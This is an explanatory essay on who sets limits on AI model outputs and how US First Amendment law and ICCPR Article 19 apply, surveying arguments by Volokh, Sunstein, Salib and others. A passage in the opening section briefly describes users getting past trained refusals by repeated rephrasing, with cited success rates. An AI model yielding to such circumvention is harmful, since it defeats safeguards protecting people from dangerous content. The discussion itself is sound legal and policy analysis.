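# Free Speech and the Limits on AI Outputs: Who Should Decide What Models May Generate

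## How a model's outputs are limited, and what free speech law protects

An output limit is any rule or mechanism that stops an AI model from generating certain content or makes it less likely to. Every major chatbot has such limits. They can cover sexual material, instructions for weapons, advice on self-harm or opinions about elections, and they differ between companies and between versions of a model. The companies that build and sell models set most of these limits, while legislators, courts and officials try to tighten or loosen them.

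People disagree about whether free speech principles forbid limits on a model's outputs, allow them or have little to do with them. They also disagree about who should set the limits: developers, users, a legislature, a regulator or the public. They can easily misunderstand each other when one side is thinking of a company's filter and the other of a criminal statute.

### Where a limit can sit

A novelist might ask a writing app that runs on a commercial language model for a scene in which a character makes a nerve agent in a garage, with accurate chemistry. Whether the app produces the scene depends on choices that several people made, some of them long before the request.

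The developer (the organisation that trains the model) first chooses the training data. A model learns by predicting the text in an enormous collection of documents, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the developer leaves out papers on chemical weapons, the model may never acquire the chemistry that the scene calls for. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes such filtering as promising against complex abilities, like helping to develop weapons, and possibly weaker against simple ones, like producing offensive text. Offensive text requires little beyond the ability to write sentences. A developer also can't be sure of catching every relevant document in a dataset this large, and filtering can remove abilities that have legitimate uses, since programmers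 and hackers use the same coding skills.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. In one common form, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind that the raters prefer. Developers also write attacks on their own models and train the models to resist them. As a result, the model learns to refuse all or part of some requests. The novelist might get a tense scene with the chemistry left vague. But a trained refusal is only a tendency, and a determined user can often get round it. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, in which attackers with ten tries still got past the safeguards about half the time.

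OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out the aims of its training in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, describes the document as a public account of how the company wants its models to behave.

The maker of the writing app also has a say. It is a deployer, an organisation that offers a model to users in a product, and it gives the model standing instructions that the novelist usually never sees. These might permit graphic violence in fiction or have the model refuse requests unrelated to writing. The developer decides how much room the deployer has. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications inside those boundaries, and users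 direct the work subject to the same constraints. The app's maker can therefore be stricter than OpenAI about nerve agents, but not more lenient.

Filters are separate pieces of software, often small models called classifiers, that check the prompt or the answer. They can block a text, alter it or flag it for a person to review. Either company can run them, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mention moderation tools that the company gives to deployers for this purpose. The novelist would find it hard to tell a filter from a trained refusal. The model may have written the whole scene, and a classifier may then have blocked it because thrillers and a poisoner's notes use many of the same words. Engineers call both kinds of technical limit guardrails.

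Usage policies are contract terms that bind the user. OpenAI warns that anyone who breaks its rules or circumvents its safeguards may lose access. A novelist who keeps rephrasing a request until the model explains the chemistry could still lose their account.

Developers layer these measures so that one can catch what another misses, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. But adding layers can also block more legitimate requests. If each of five layers wrongly stopped one innocent request in a hundred, and their errors were unrelated, together they would stop nearly five in a hundred.

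All this applies to hosted models, which stay on a company's servers. Control works quite differently for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, letting anyone download, run and modify them.

| Where the limit sits | Who controls it in a hosted model | Who controls it after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer, though later fine-tuning can add some of what it left out |
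| Training towards refusal | Developer | Developer at first; whoever runs the model can retrain it |
| Standing instructions | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Whoever runs the model |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Developer, deployer or both | Whoever runs the model, if they install any |
| Usage policies and account bans | Developer and deployer | A licence may set terms, but there is no account to close |

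Only the effects of training travel with the file, and further fine-tuning can wear those down.

### The First Amendment as a series of questions

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts apply the same rule to states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, cautions that no single test decides every case. Judges work through a series of questions, and the answer to an early one can settle the case.

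In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, a philosopher's survey of the field, Brown (2026) imagines two laws. In the first, a government orders AI companies above a certain size to keep their chatbots from giving detailed weapons instructions, generating dangerous conspiracy theories or encouraging self-harm. In the second, a different government, worried about a liberal bias in popular chatbots, orders companies to make the political information they offer reflect diverse viewpoints.

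**Is a government acting?** The Free Speech Clause generally constrains only governments, a principle that lawyers call the state action rule. Both of Brown's laws clearly count as government action, as do prosecutions and rules at public universities. Damages in a private lawsuit also count. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), written for the free speech group FIRE, traces this point to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court rejected Alabama's argument that the case was merely one private party suing another, holding that a state uses its power when its courts punish speech.

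If a developer itself decides that its model will not write nerve agent chemistry, the novelist has no First Amendment claim against the developer, because no government has acted. The developer may have its own First Amendment claim if a state orders it to answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court treated editorial judgment as speech when a company, like a publisher, chooses what to include, exclude and emphasise in shaping other people's expression into a product.

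People who call such refusals censorship need not be confused about the law, because their complaint is moral. They may object to a company withholding an answer much as they would to a government doing so, especially if a few companies supply most of the answers. Brown describes an argument philosophers have made about social media, that platforms controlling much of the public's attention hold something close to legal power over their users' speech, so users may have a moral right against private censorship. The argument applies less well to chatbots. A platform that deletes a post takes away the author's audience, whereas the novelist who is refused an answer can still write the scene and publish it anywhere.

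Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it publishes or generates, and the First Amendment forbids it once it amounts to coercion. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA pursue its claim that a New York official had punished its advocacy by coercing regulated firms into dropping it as a client. The same issue could arise if an AI company made its model refuse certain requests after a threatening call from a regulator, even if no statute required the refusal.

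**Does the rule affect speech?** The law defines speech broadly to include words, photographs, films, video games and some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest. Making and distributing such material also counts. Laws that compel people to convey a message raise the same concern as laws that silence them. By contrast, a law aimed at conduct that expresses nothing may need only a rational basis. For example, a limit on how much water a data centre may draw would not regulate speech, even though it would raise the price of chatbot answers.

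The law has not settled whether a machine has standing to sue, so anyone who claims free speech protection for a model's outputs must identify who holds the right. Lawyers dispute all three candidates that Brown names: the AI system, the developer, and the user. The user may have a listener's right, which is a right to receive information regardless of what rights its source has.

**Does the rule turn on content or viewpoint?** A content-based law regulates speech by its subject or message. Brown's first law is content-based because applying it requires looking at what the chatbot wrote. Viewpoint discrimination, the worst form of content-based regulation, restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses, as a ban on chatbot answers that criticise the president would. *Free Speech*, a shorter Congressional Research Service paper on these laws, says they draw special suspicion because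 a government may use them to suppress unpopular ideas, and that courts have sometimes struck them down without further analysis. Brown's second law is harder to classify. It favours no opinion on its face, but judges also look at a law's design and purpose, and this one was meant to correct a political lean.

A content-neutral law applies regardless of the message. The standard example is a limit on the volume of music at a bandshell in a public park. A cap on how many messages a chatbot may send per hour, whatever they are about, would probably qualify.

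**Does the speech fall in an unprotected category?** Most speech is protected, and a government may restrict it only if the restriction passes a demanding constitutional test. The Supreme Court has recognised a few historical exceptions, including defamation, fraud, obscenity, child pornography, true threats, fighting words and incitement to imminent lawless action. Speech that is integral to a crime is also unprotected. Tone gives the example of a stranger who coaches someone through robbing a specific bank and suggests where to hide the money.

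US law has no general free speech exception for hateful speech, falsehood as such or dangerous technical information, so a US government could not simply ban much of what companies train their models to refuse. Even within an unprotected category, a government may not single out some ideas for punishment. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against fighting words because it covered only those that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

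**Which level of scrutiny applies?** If the speech is protected, a court weighs the government's reasons for the law, and how strictly it does so depends on the answers to the earlier questions. Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. The government rarely succeeds. Content-neutral laws and restrictions on commercial speech, such as advertising, usually face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. Some laws that require a company to disclose plain facts about its own product face an even easier test. Under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, the government must show a real harm rather than a conjectured one.

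Under strict scrutiny, the government could show a compelling interest in banning weapons instructions, because the Supreme Court has recognized both national security and the physical and psychological well-being of minors as compelling interests. The dispute would be over how closely the ban fits those interests, including whether it also stops novelists and chemistry students, whether a narrower rule confined to workable synthesis routes would be enough, and whether the same text would remain freely available in print. The clause on "dangerous conspiracy theories" would be much less likely to survive, because it names no category of unprotected speech and lets an official decide which theories are dangerous.

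A lawsuit's chances also depend on its form. A facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law entirely, while an as-applied challenge contests only its use against a particular party. The Supreme Court disfavours facial challenges because they often rest on speculation about how officials will enforce the law, so a company that challenges an AI statute before anyone has enforced it will find it harder to win.

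### The test in Article 19

Outside the United States, the usual reference point is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, including the United States. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. The treaty thus states the listener's right explicitly, whereas US lawyers have to derive it from case law. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explains in *General comment No. 34* (2011) that a state may restrict the right only if the restriction passes every part of a single test.

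- **Legality.** A law must set out the restriction, publicly and precisely enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and must not hand officials unfettered discretion. A ban on "harmful AI content" with no definition would probably fail here.
- **Legitimate aim.** The state may act only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The list is closed.
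- **Necessity and proportionality.** The restriction must be necessary for the aim, must be the least intrusive instrument that could achieve it, and must be in proportion to the interest at stake. The state has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

In one of the Committee's examples, a ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect another community's language, fails the necessity test if the state could protect that language without restricting expression.

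The Committee wrote before modern chatbots existed, but it applied the test to websites, search engines and any other electronic system for disseminating information. It added that restrictions should generally target specific content, and that generic bans on a system are incompatible with the treaty. On that reading, a state would find it much harder to justify banning a whole chatbot than banning one kind of answer.

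US law and Article 19 reach many of the same results in different ways. US judges sort speech and laws into types and then choose a level of scrutiny, while Article 19 applies one test to every restriction. The treaty is usually considered more tolerant of restrictions, and it does allow some that US courts would reject, to protect public morals or the rights of others. But it can be stricter about how a government pursues its aims. A content-neutral US law can survive intermediate scrutiny without being the least restrictive option, whereas the UN Human Rights Committee always requires the least intrusive one. The Committee also rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about historical events.

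Legal systems differ most on hate speech. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In its *Reservations and Declarations*, the United States rejects any reading of Article 20 that would restrict speech its Constitution protects. The treaty could therefore require another state to prohibit a model output that the US Congress has no power to prohibit.

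The other large difference concerns private power. The Committee holds that states must protect people from private acts that would impair freedom of expression, so far as the right can apply between private parties, and must act against undue dominance by private media groups. The First Amendment imposes no such duty. But the treaty binds states, so the novelist could not use it to sue a developer and could at most use it to argue that a government should step in.

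### Law, morals and authority

Countries' laws differ on whether a government may require or forbid the nerve agent refusal, and those laws do not settle whether the refusal is morally right. The First Amendment would not stop a US company from building a chatbot that refuses to discuss one political party, but that does not make the choice admirable. Similarly, the fact that a legislature cannot ban a vile but protected answer is not a reason for a decent company to provide it.

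People who agree about the law and about what the model should do still disagree about who should decide. One person might think the refusal was correct but object that a few employees of a private company made the choice for hundreds of millions of users. Another might think the refusal was silly, given what chemistry textbooks already print, but still prefer to leave the decision to companies, because a competitor can correct one company's mistake, while a legislature's mistake binds every company.

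## The case that AI outputs are protected speech

Hardly anyone who wants courts to protect AI outputs thinks that the AI itself has free speech rights. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) writes that AI has no more of these rights than a toaster or a blanket. He adds that in the only case he could find on an animal's First Amendment rights, the court ruled against the animal, a talking cat. According to Salib (2024), Toni Massaro and Helen Norton have argued that nothing in existing law rules out rights for a sufficiently complex AI, but the case for protecting AI outputs doesn't depend on their argument.

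The case that AI outputs are protected speech needs a person whose rights a restriction would infringe. Its defenders point to the reader of the output, the user who speaks with the model's help, or the developer that shaped the model. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) make all three arguments and think the reader's is the strongest. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the think tank TechFreedom, relies on the reader and the developer. A court needs to accept only one of the three arguments to apply the First Amendment, but they protect different people, and each includes a step that an opponent can reasonably reject.

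### The reader's right to receive information

The listener argument has three premises: that the First Amendment protects people's freedom to receive information and ideas as well as to express them, that this freedom doesn't depend on whether the source has any rights, and that a chatbot's answer is the relevant kind of information, since a person can read it, weigh it and change their mind. If all three are true, a state that suppresses the answer infringes the reader's rights even if no one legally counts as the speaker.

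The best authority for protecting speech whether or not its source has rights is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted a copy of the *Peking Review*, a magazine from communist China. A federal law let the Postal Service hold back such propaganda until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it limited the addressee's rights, without relying on any right of the sender. Justice Brennan, concurring, thought it unclear whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda, but he voted against the law because the recipients had their own right to receive it.

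*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) goes further in one respect, because the material itself had no protection. Officers looking for evidence of illegal bookmaking in Robert Stanley's home found three pornographic films, and Georgia convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and said that the Constitution "protects the right to receive information and ideas". Barthold admits that the opinion also relies partly on the privacy of the home, but answers that people should have a right to use a chatbot at home too. The comparison is limited, because Stanley already had the films in his house, while a chatbot user is asking a company to send something new. *Lamont* is therefore the closer precedent.

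Volokh and colleagues prefer this argument partly because it fits the usual reasons for protecting free speech. If the aim is to let citizens govern themselves or find out what is true, the audience does much of the deciding. They note that the Supreme Court has protected advertising and corporate speech largely for the audience's sake. They also point out that although courts periodically hold that the dead have no constitutional rights, a ban on Machiavelli would plainly wrong his living readers. In an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) gives more everyday examples, such as a patient who asks about a diagnosis or a tenant who asks about her legal rights.

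The precedents show that a source can lack rights, but they all involved text written by people, including the *Peking Review* and Machiavelli's work. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) challenge the argument on this point in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that models have no intentions, so their outputs are not speech and a right to receive speech doesn't cover them. In Stanford Law School's recorded discussion *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026), the legal scholar Tsesis also resists basing protection for AI outputs on listeners' rights, because he sees the First Amendment's core purpose as protecting human expression and self-government. He holds this view even though another speaker reminds him that the abolitionists fought for the public's right to hear as well as their own right to speak.

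Volokh and colleagues reply that the right rests on a communication's value to the listener, which doesn't depend on who or what composed it. Lyons would stop looking for a human speaker. He cites *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though players determine what happens on screen. The case supports his view less than he suggests, because people wrote the games' characters and dialogue. Volokh and colleagues' reply is better, but it is an argument about the right's purpose, and no court had settled the point when they made it.

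The argument from a right to receive information also needs a limit. Sunstein tests it on the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that answers any question with a stock phrase such as "Most likely". He supposes that a legislature requires the toy to answer favourably whenever someone asks about the president, and concludes that the law would be unconstitutional. Many people would agree, but the right to receive information can't be the whole reason, because the toy has no information to give. The law seems wrong because of the government's motive. So the example supports a rule against political favouritism better than it supports a general right to whatever a machine produces.

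The argument's supporters disagree about how settled it is. Sunstein builds on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Marxist, as a foreigner seeking entry, had no First Amendment right to rely on, but the Court accepted that the professors did. It still ruled for the government because nations have special power over their borders. Sunstein thinks the Court's recognition of the professors' rights is what matters for AI. Barthold leaves the case off his list of supporting precedents and calls it "a wash". Yet Barthold describes the right to information as rock solid, while Sunstein says it is still unanswered whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI.

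### The model as the user's tool

People also use models to say things. They ask a model to write a first draft of a letter, fill a gap in an essay, or summarize a subject they plan to write about. The user argument is that a government restricts speech when it restricts the technology people use to speak, and that language models are such a technology.

Volokh and colleagues' main precedents are rulings from several federal appeals courts that recognise a right to record police officers in public. A person who is filming isn't yet saying anything to anyone, but the courts protected the recording because the person could later show it to others. Volokh and colleagues add that the word "press" in the First Amendment refers to a machine, and that the Supreme Court has since extended protection to film, cable television and the internet. Barthold cites an older case, from 1983, in which the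 Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the bulk use of paper and ink. By his account, the state had insisted that it was regulating only a newspaper's materials.

The novelist with the nerve agent scene would naturally make this argument, since the scene is going into a book with the novelist's name on it. Sunstein likewise treats the AI as the instrument of a person who prompts it to write something critical of the president, and he says it doesn't matter which of them produced the words.

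Opponents will challenge the comparison with a camera. A photographer picks the subject, the angle and the moment, while someone who types "write something rude about the mayor" picks a subject and leaves every word to the model. Volokh and colleagues answer that a person with a recorder mostly decides what to record and when, and that a prompt is a decision of the same kind. In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to protect the AI-generated images in a graphic novel, for lack of human authorship. But copyright depends on who created a work, while free speech law also protects people who share what others created, such as someone handing out another person's pamphlet. By the same reasoning, a user who reads a model's draft, agrees with it and posts it has a good claim to protection, however little of it they wrote.

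A narrower difficulty is that the argument covers only people who have something to say. Lyons's tenant wants to know whether her landlord can evict her, and she may never publish anything about it. Volokh and colleagues try to include some people like her by counting research that leads to later speech. But if that is enough, the argument protects nearly every source of knowledge and becomes a roundabout version of the listener argument. The recording cases are also limited authority, because they come from courts below the Supreme Court and are clearest about recording government officials, whom the public has a particular interest in watching.

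### The developer as editor

A developer chooses a model's training data, the behaviour that training rewards and what the guardrails block. Under the developer argument, those decisions are editorial judgment, like a newspaper's choice of what to print. Barthold gives the example of Chinese models, which he says are trained on data vetted by the Communist Party and reproduce its opinions. He also cites Google's image generator Gemini, which drew Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. He argues that people were angry with Google because they understood that it controlled the opinions they were seeing. He may be right about why they were angry, but customers also blame companies for faulty products, and blame alone doesn't show that a product is its maker's speech.

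The legal support comes from the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large social media platforms from suppressing posts, and the Texas law barred them from removing or demoting a post because of its viewpoint. Justice Kagan's majority opinion treated a platform's selection of posts as editorial judgment, and reasoned that an editor who accepts almost everything keeps the right to reject the rest. The Court had reasoned the same way in *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston whose organisers accepted nearly everyone except a gay and lesbian group. A state also may not override an editor's choices only because it wants a better balance of views. Kagan added that editorial choice is expressive whether or not the material comes from third parties, which matters for AI because a model composes text that nobody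 submitted.

*Moody* is limited authority for this argument. The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. It discussed social media feeds to guide those courts, and five justices joined the part of the opinion that applied the editorial principles to the feeds. Justice Thomas objected that this discussion was dictum, a remark that is unnecessary to the decision and that later courts need not follow. Barthold concedes that it was unnecessary but notes that it was not a casual aside.

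In a footnote, the majority also declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A state could argue that a chatbot works the same way, since it answers whatever the user asks. The developer could reply that it has rules that apply no matter who is asking, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, and that similar rules, Facebook's Community Standards, persuaded the Court.

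Justice Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about how algorithms might change the analysis. If people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them, she thought the First Amendment protects their decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like. She also imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to determine what is hateful. She asked, but didn't answer, whether a human being has made an expressive choice in that case, and suggested that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform does and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. Volokh (2024) points out in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that Justice Alito raised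 a similar doubt in an opinion that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined, so four of the nine justices have expressed it.

Barthold thinks a test of human choice is wrong and unworkable. He reads *Hurley* as protecting the parade itself, so its organisers would have had the same rights even if they had let everybody march. To show that the test is unworkable, he asks how much choice would be enough. Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land. Librarians don't know every opinion in their collections. A newspaper editor may run an article on a gut feeling, as a favour to a friend or on the toss of a coin, and nobody wants judges to inquire into the reason. In Barthold's view, if a human made some choice anywhere along the chain, the only remaining question is whether the end product is expressive.

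Barthold is right that judges would find it hard to measure degrees of choice, but his examples are less persuasive as a defence of everything a model writes. Pollock could look at a finished canvas before he let anyone else see it, and the books in a library all have authors, whereas a developer releases a model that will write millions of answers none of its employees will read. Barthold's own test also requires some human choice, and if a remote choice is enough, it is hard to see which machine would fail the test.

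Volokh and colleagues, who are on the same side, also worry that the developer argument may prove too much. A company influences what it says in many ways, from hiring staff to saving money to spend on speech later, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of them. They would rather rest the case on users. Sunstein sees a limit too, since a government that restricts the speech of Frankenstein's monster probably hasn't violated Dr Frankenstein's rights. Salib's more thorough objection is that developers build models to say nearly everything, so they aren't using them to convey a message of their own.

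Barrett's distinctions suggest that a developer's claim is strongest for what its model refuses to say. If a company writes a detailed policy against praising terrorist attacks and trains a classifier to enforce it, the classifier carries out a decision that people made. If the company tells the model to avoid "harmful" answers and leaves the model to decide what that means, the situation is close to the case that troubled Barrett. If the model gives a tenant an answer about eviction that nobody at the company foresaw, the developer can point only to its general choices about training.

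Developers' and readers' interests can also conflict. Mei (2026) argues that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control, and that this shift risks detaching the First Amendment from its democratic purposes. If a state ordered developers to have their models answer questions they now refuse, readers would receive more information, so they would have little reason to object under the listener argument. Under the developer argument, however, courts would treat the order much as the Supreme Court treated the Texas law in *Moody*.

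### A law against criticising the governor

Suppose a state forbids any chatbot available to its residents from making a negative statement about the governor. Praise and neutral remarks are allowed, truth is no defence, and the company pays a fine for each violation. Sunstein imagines a law like this about the president. Draft rules from China's internet regulator in April 2023 would similarly have forbidden companies to make negative statements about the nation's leaders.

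If the First Amendment applies, the law is almost certainly unconstitutional, because it punishes one opinion and permits the opposite one. Sunstein describes the prohibition on such viewpoint discrimination as "close to irrebuttable". The state's best defence is therefore that the First Amendment doesn't apply, because the law silences only machines. Sunstein holds that a law violates the First Amendment only if it violates someone's rights. He therefore rejects the argument that a law like this might be void even without a victim because the text forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and doesn't specify whose speech.

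The user argument identifies someone whose speech is restricted, but only in some cases. If the state bars a model from helping a columnist draft an attack on the governor's budget, she can say that the state has interfered with her writing. The state can't answer that she is free to write it unaided, just as it couldn't ban cameras because people can draw. But a resident who only wants to know why the governor closed a hospital, and whether the critics have a point, has no speech of his own at stake.

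The developer would have a decent case as well. It has chosen to let its model discuss politicians' records, good and bad, and the state is overriding that choice. The state would use Barrett's question to argue that nobody at the company decided to criticise this governor. I expect the developer would win, though it might first have to prove a good deal about how it trained the model. Barrett warned that such disputes will be "fact intensive".

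Barrett notes that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a developer in China whose chatbot criticised a governor would have no First Amendment claim of its own. Its American readers could still claim a right to receive the chatbot's output, as Lamont did when the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*.

Only the listener argument defeats the law in all these situations. It protects the columnist, the curious resident and the reader of a Chinese chatbot. It would also cover a bot that posts about the governor unprompted, as long as people read the posts. The state can't avoid the argument by fining companies instead of readers. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made a bookseller liable for obscene books even if he didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that he would protect himself by stocking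 fewer books, which would leave the public with less to read. Readers might not have to sue, either. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, let the company assert its users' rights, although it was not yet willing to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

If AI outputs had no protection at all, the law would look like a rule about appliances, and the state would need only a rational basis for it, such as preventing mistakes about public officials. Sunstein calls this an "abhorrent conclusion" because it would let a democratic government control an increasingly important source of speech. Barthold adds that such a government could dictate what models say, for example that the 2020 election was stolen.

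Someone who denies that outputs are speech might still object that the state passed this law to suppress criticism, and that this purpose is unconstitutional whatever the law regulates. *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* offers some support, since it forbids governments to favour some messages over others even when they regulate fighting words. But fighting words are still words that one person says to another, and this objection repeats Sunstein's shortcut, which needs a victim. Anyone who names the resident as the victim has accepted the listener argument, or the user argument if they name the columnist instead.

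Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, treated a political ranking by ChatGPT as possible consumer misrepresentation. FIRE objected that he was turning protected political speech into grounds for a fraud investigation.

### What protection would leave open to regulation

Protecting AI outputs as speech would not make AI companies immune from the law. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, accepts that a state may punish chatbot outputs that fall into the existing exceptions, such as defamation. Sunstein says more generally that speech the First Amendment doesn't protect is just as unprotected when it comes from an AI. He lists bribery, extortion and false advertising, and the same rule covers fraud, another recognised exception. In April 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and it did. A drug company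 that ran the advertisement couldn't defend itself by saying that a machine wrote it.

Lyons and Sunstein would even like to expand one of the exceptions to free speech protection. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects computer-generated child pornography if it isn't obscene, and both suggest that the Court should reconsider that ruling now that the technology has changed.

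Applying the old exceptions to a chatbot takes care. Sunstein thinks that if a user asks for a libel about a neighbour and gets one, nobody has been libelled until the user posts it. Volokh describes an employer who looks up a job applicant and reads a false, damaging summary written by an AI, and that one reader is enough for defamation law. The positions are compatible because the user who asked for a libel knows it is made up, while the employer doesn't. Sunstein also warns that a law simply banning AI from producing "unprotected speech" might be unconstitutionally vague, because the exceptions are so complicated.

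The arguments for protecting AI outputs don't settle whether a state may forbid a model from giving the novelist the chemistry of a nerve agent. Volokh calls it a difficult and unresolved question whether the First Amendment protects accurate information that some readers could use to commit crimes, such as how to build a bomb. Whatever the answer is for publishers, he expects similar rules for AI companies.

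Rules that don't depend on what a model says are easier to defend. Barthold accepts that states can regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use, and Lyons expects courts to apply intermediate scrutiny to privacy requirements. They differ over disclosure rules, such as a duty to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Lyons thinks intermediate scrutiny is likely for these too. Barthold wants strict scrutiny for any disclosure a chatbot must make, unless the disclosure concerns a commercial transaction and prevents deception. Volokh and colleagues are less concerned about disclosure rules, because a disclosure gives the listener more information, and the listener's interest is their main reason for protecting the output. But a developer who claims an editor's rights will see the same reminder as the government forcing it to speak.

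## The case that AI outputs are nobody's protected speech

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, concludes that nobody can claim the strongest First Amendment protection for what a model produces. He is motivated by a practical problem with safety laws, which have to test a model's outputs because developers don't write its weights by hand and nobody can inspect them well enough to certify that they are safe. If courts treat those outputs as protected speech, he expects the laws most likely to prevent a disaster to be hard to defend.

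### Four possible speakers

Salib argues that an AI output is protected speech only if it communicates something from someone who has First Amendment rights, and that the creator, the user, the model and the company all fail that test.

Salib begins with the people who build the model. Someone who makes an expressive video game is trying to convey an idea. In *Papers, Please*, for example, the player checks passports at the border of a totalitarian state, and if random events kept suggesting that the regime was humane, the game would no longer convey its designer's ideas. The people who build language models, by contrast, want a system that can write on nearly any subject and take nearly any side. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a beetle that probably nobody at OpenAI wanted to discuss. An output may match a developer's opinion, but Salib treats this as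 a coincidence, like a stopped watch showing the right time.

Training a model to behave well doesn't change his answer. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody would take the remark as the mother's message, and she may not like Jennifer at all. On this view, fine-tuning resembles an upbringing because it instils values or a style without dictating particular sentences. A model trained on Buddhist values would still have to answer questions about the weather and the Beatles.

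Salib thinks a model's output is not the user's speech, even if the request is very detailed. He compares the user to an imagined woman, Amber, who asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo. Betty's poem, which GPT-4 actually wrote, mentions cream, which the traditional recipe doesn't contain. Any mistake is Betty's, because Amber only asked and listened. But if Amber likes the haiku and walks down the street chanting it, the chant is her speech. Likewise, an AI-written slogan that a user reads and then posts is the user's speech. Salib also allows a small exception for someone who has a model repeat her own words.

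He thinks the model may well be a speaker but has no First Amendment rights. Most people don't have them either, since the Constitution doesn't protect foreign citizens outside US territory. He adds that giving software rights would raise questions that earlier extensions of rights did not, such as whether every copy of a model would get a vote.

The remaining possible speaker is the company. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court reasoned that corporations have speech rights so that people don't lose theirs by organising as a corporation. Salib argues that a company therefore has no speech right in an output that no person can claim as speech.

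The first step is the weakest. In *Hurley*, the parade case, the Supreme Court said that speech doesn't need a narrow, easily stated message to be protected. Developers also care a great deal about some outputs. If a company writes a policy on how its model should respond to a suicidal user, tests the responses and retrains the model until they comply, those responses are much closer to a message than the facts about the rootworm. No parent has that much control over a child, so the comparison works for most of what a model writes, but not for behaviour its developer has specified in detail.

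### Speech certainty and missing intent

In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) argue that words are speech only if the speaker can identify them with certainty at the moment of speaking. A listener may misunderstand whether "I saw her duck" refers to a bird or a boxer's sudden movement, but the speaker knows which four words came out. Austin and Levy find support in founding-era dictionaries, most of which define speech as the expression of thoughts in words. They think nobody stated the principle earlier because all speech satisfied it.

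Austin and Levy test the principle on two imaginary social networks. One founder hates vegetables and writes code that rejects any post containing the word "eggplant". The other wants only pictures of plums. She has calculated that a picture is probably of a plum if at least 70 per cent of it is purple, so her code admits only those pictures. Some lilacs will get through, but she knows exactly what rule the code will follow, so Austin and Levy count the resulting feed as her speech. With machine learning, the algorithm derives its own rule from examples, and the programmer can't be certain what it will admit. They therefore deny protection to the feeds that such algorithms produce. They write mainly about social media, but their reasoning covers chatbots too.

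The plum network poses a problem because its founder can no more predict the next picture than a developer can predict a model's next sentence. Austin and Levy reply that her code will do exactly what she wrote. But a computer also applies a model's weights exactly as they stand. The difference is that a person wrote the network's code but not the model's weights, which is a point about authorship rather than certainty. Austin and Levy would even protect an eighteenth-century dice game for composing music as its maker's speech, although the maker couldn't have predicted the tune.

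Moses (2026) argues more simply, in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, that machine-learning output deserves no protection at the moment of generation because it isn't human. Moses adds that the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech "absent some connection to a user or receiver". That is a large concession, since almost every chatbot answer has a receiver.

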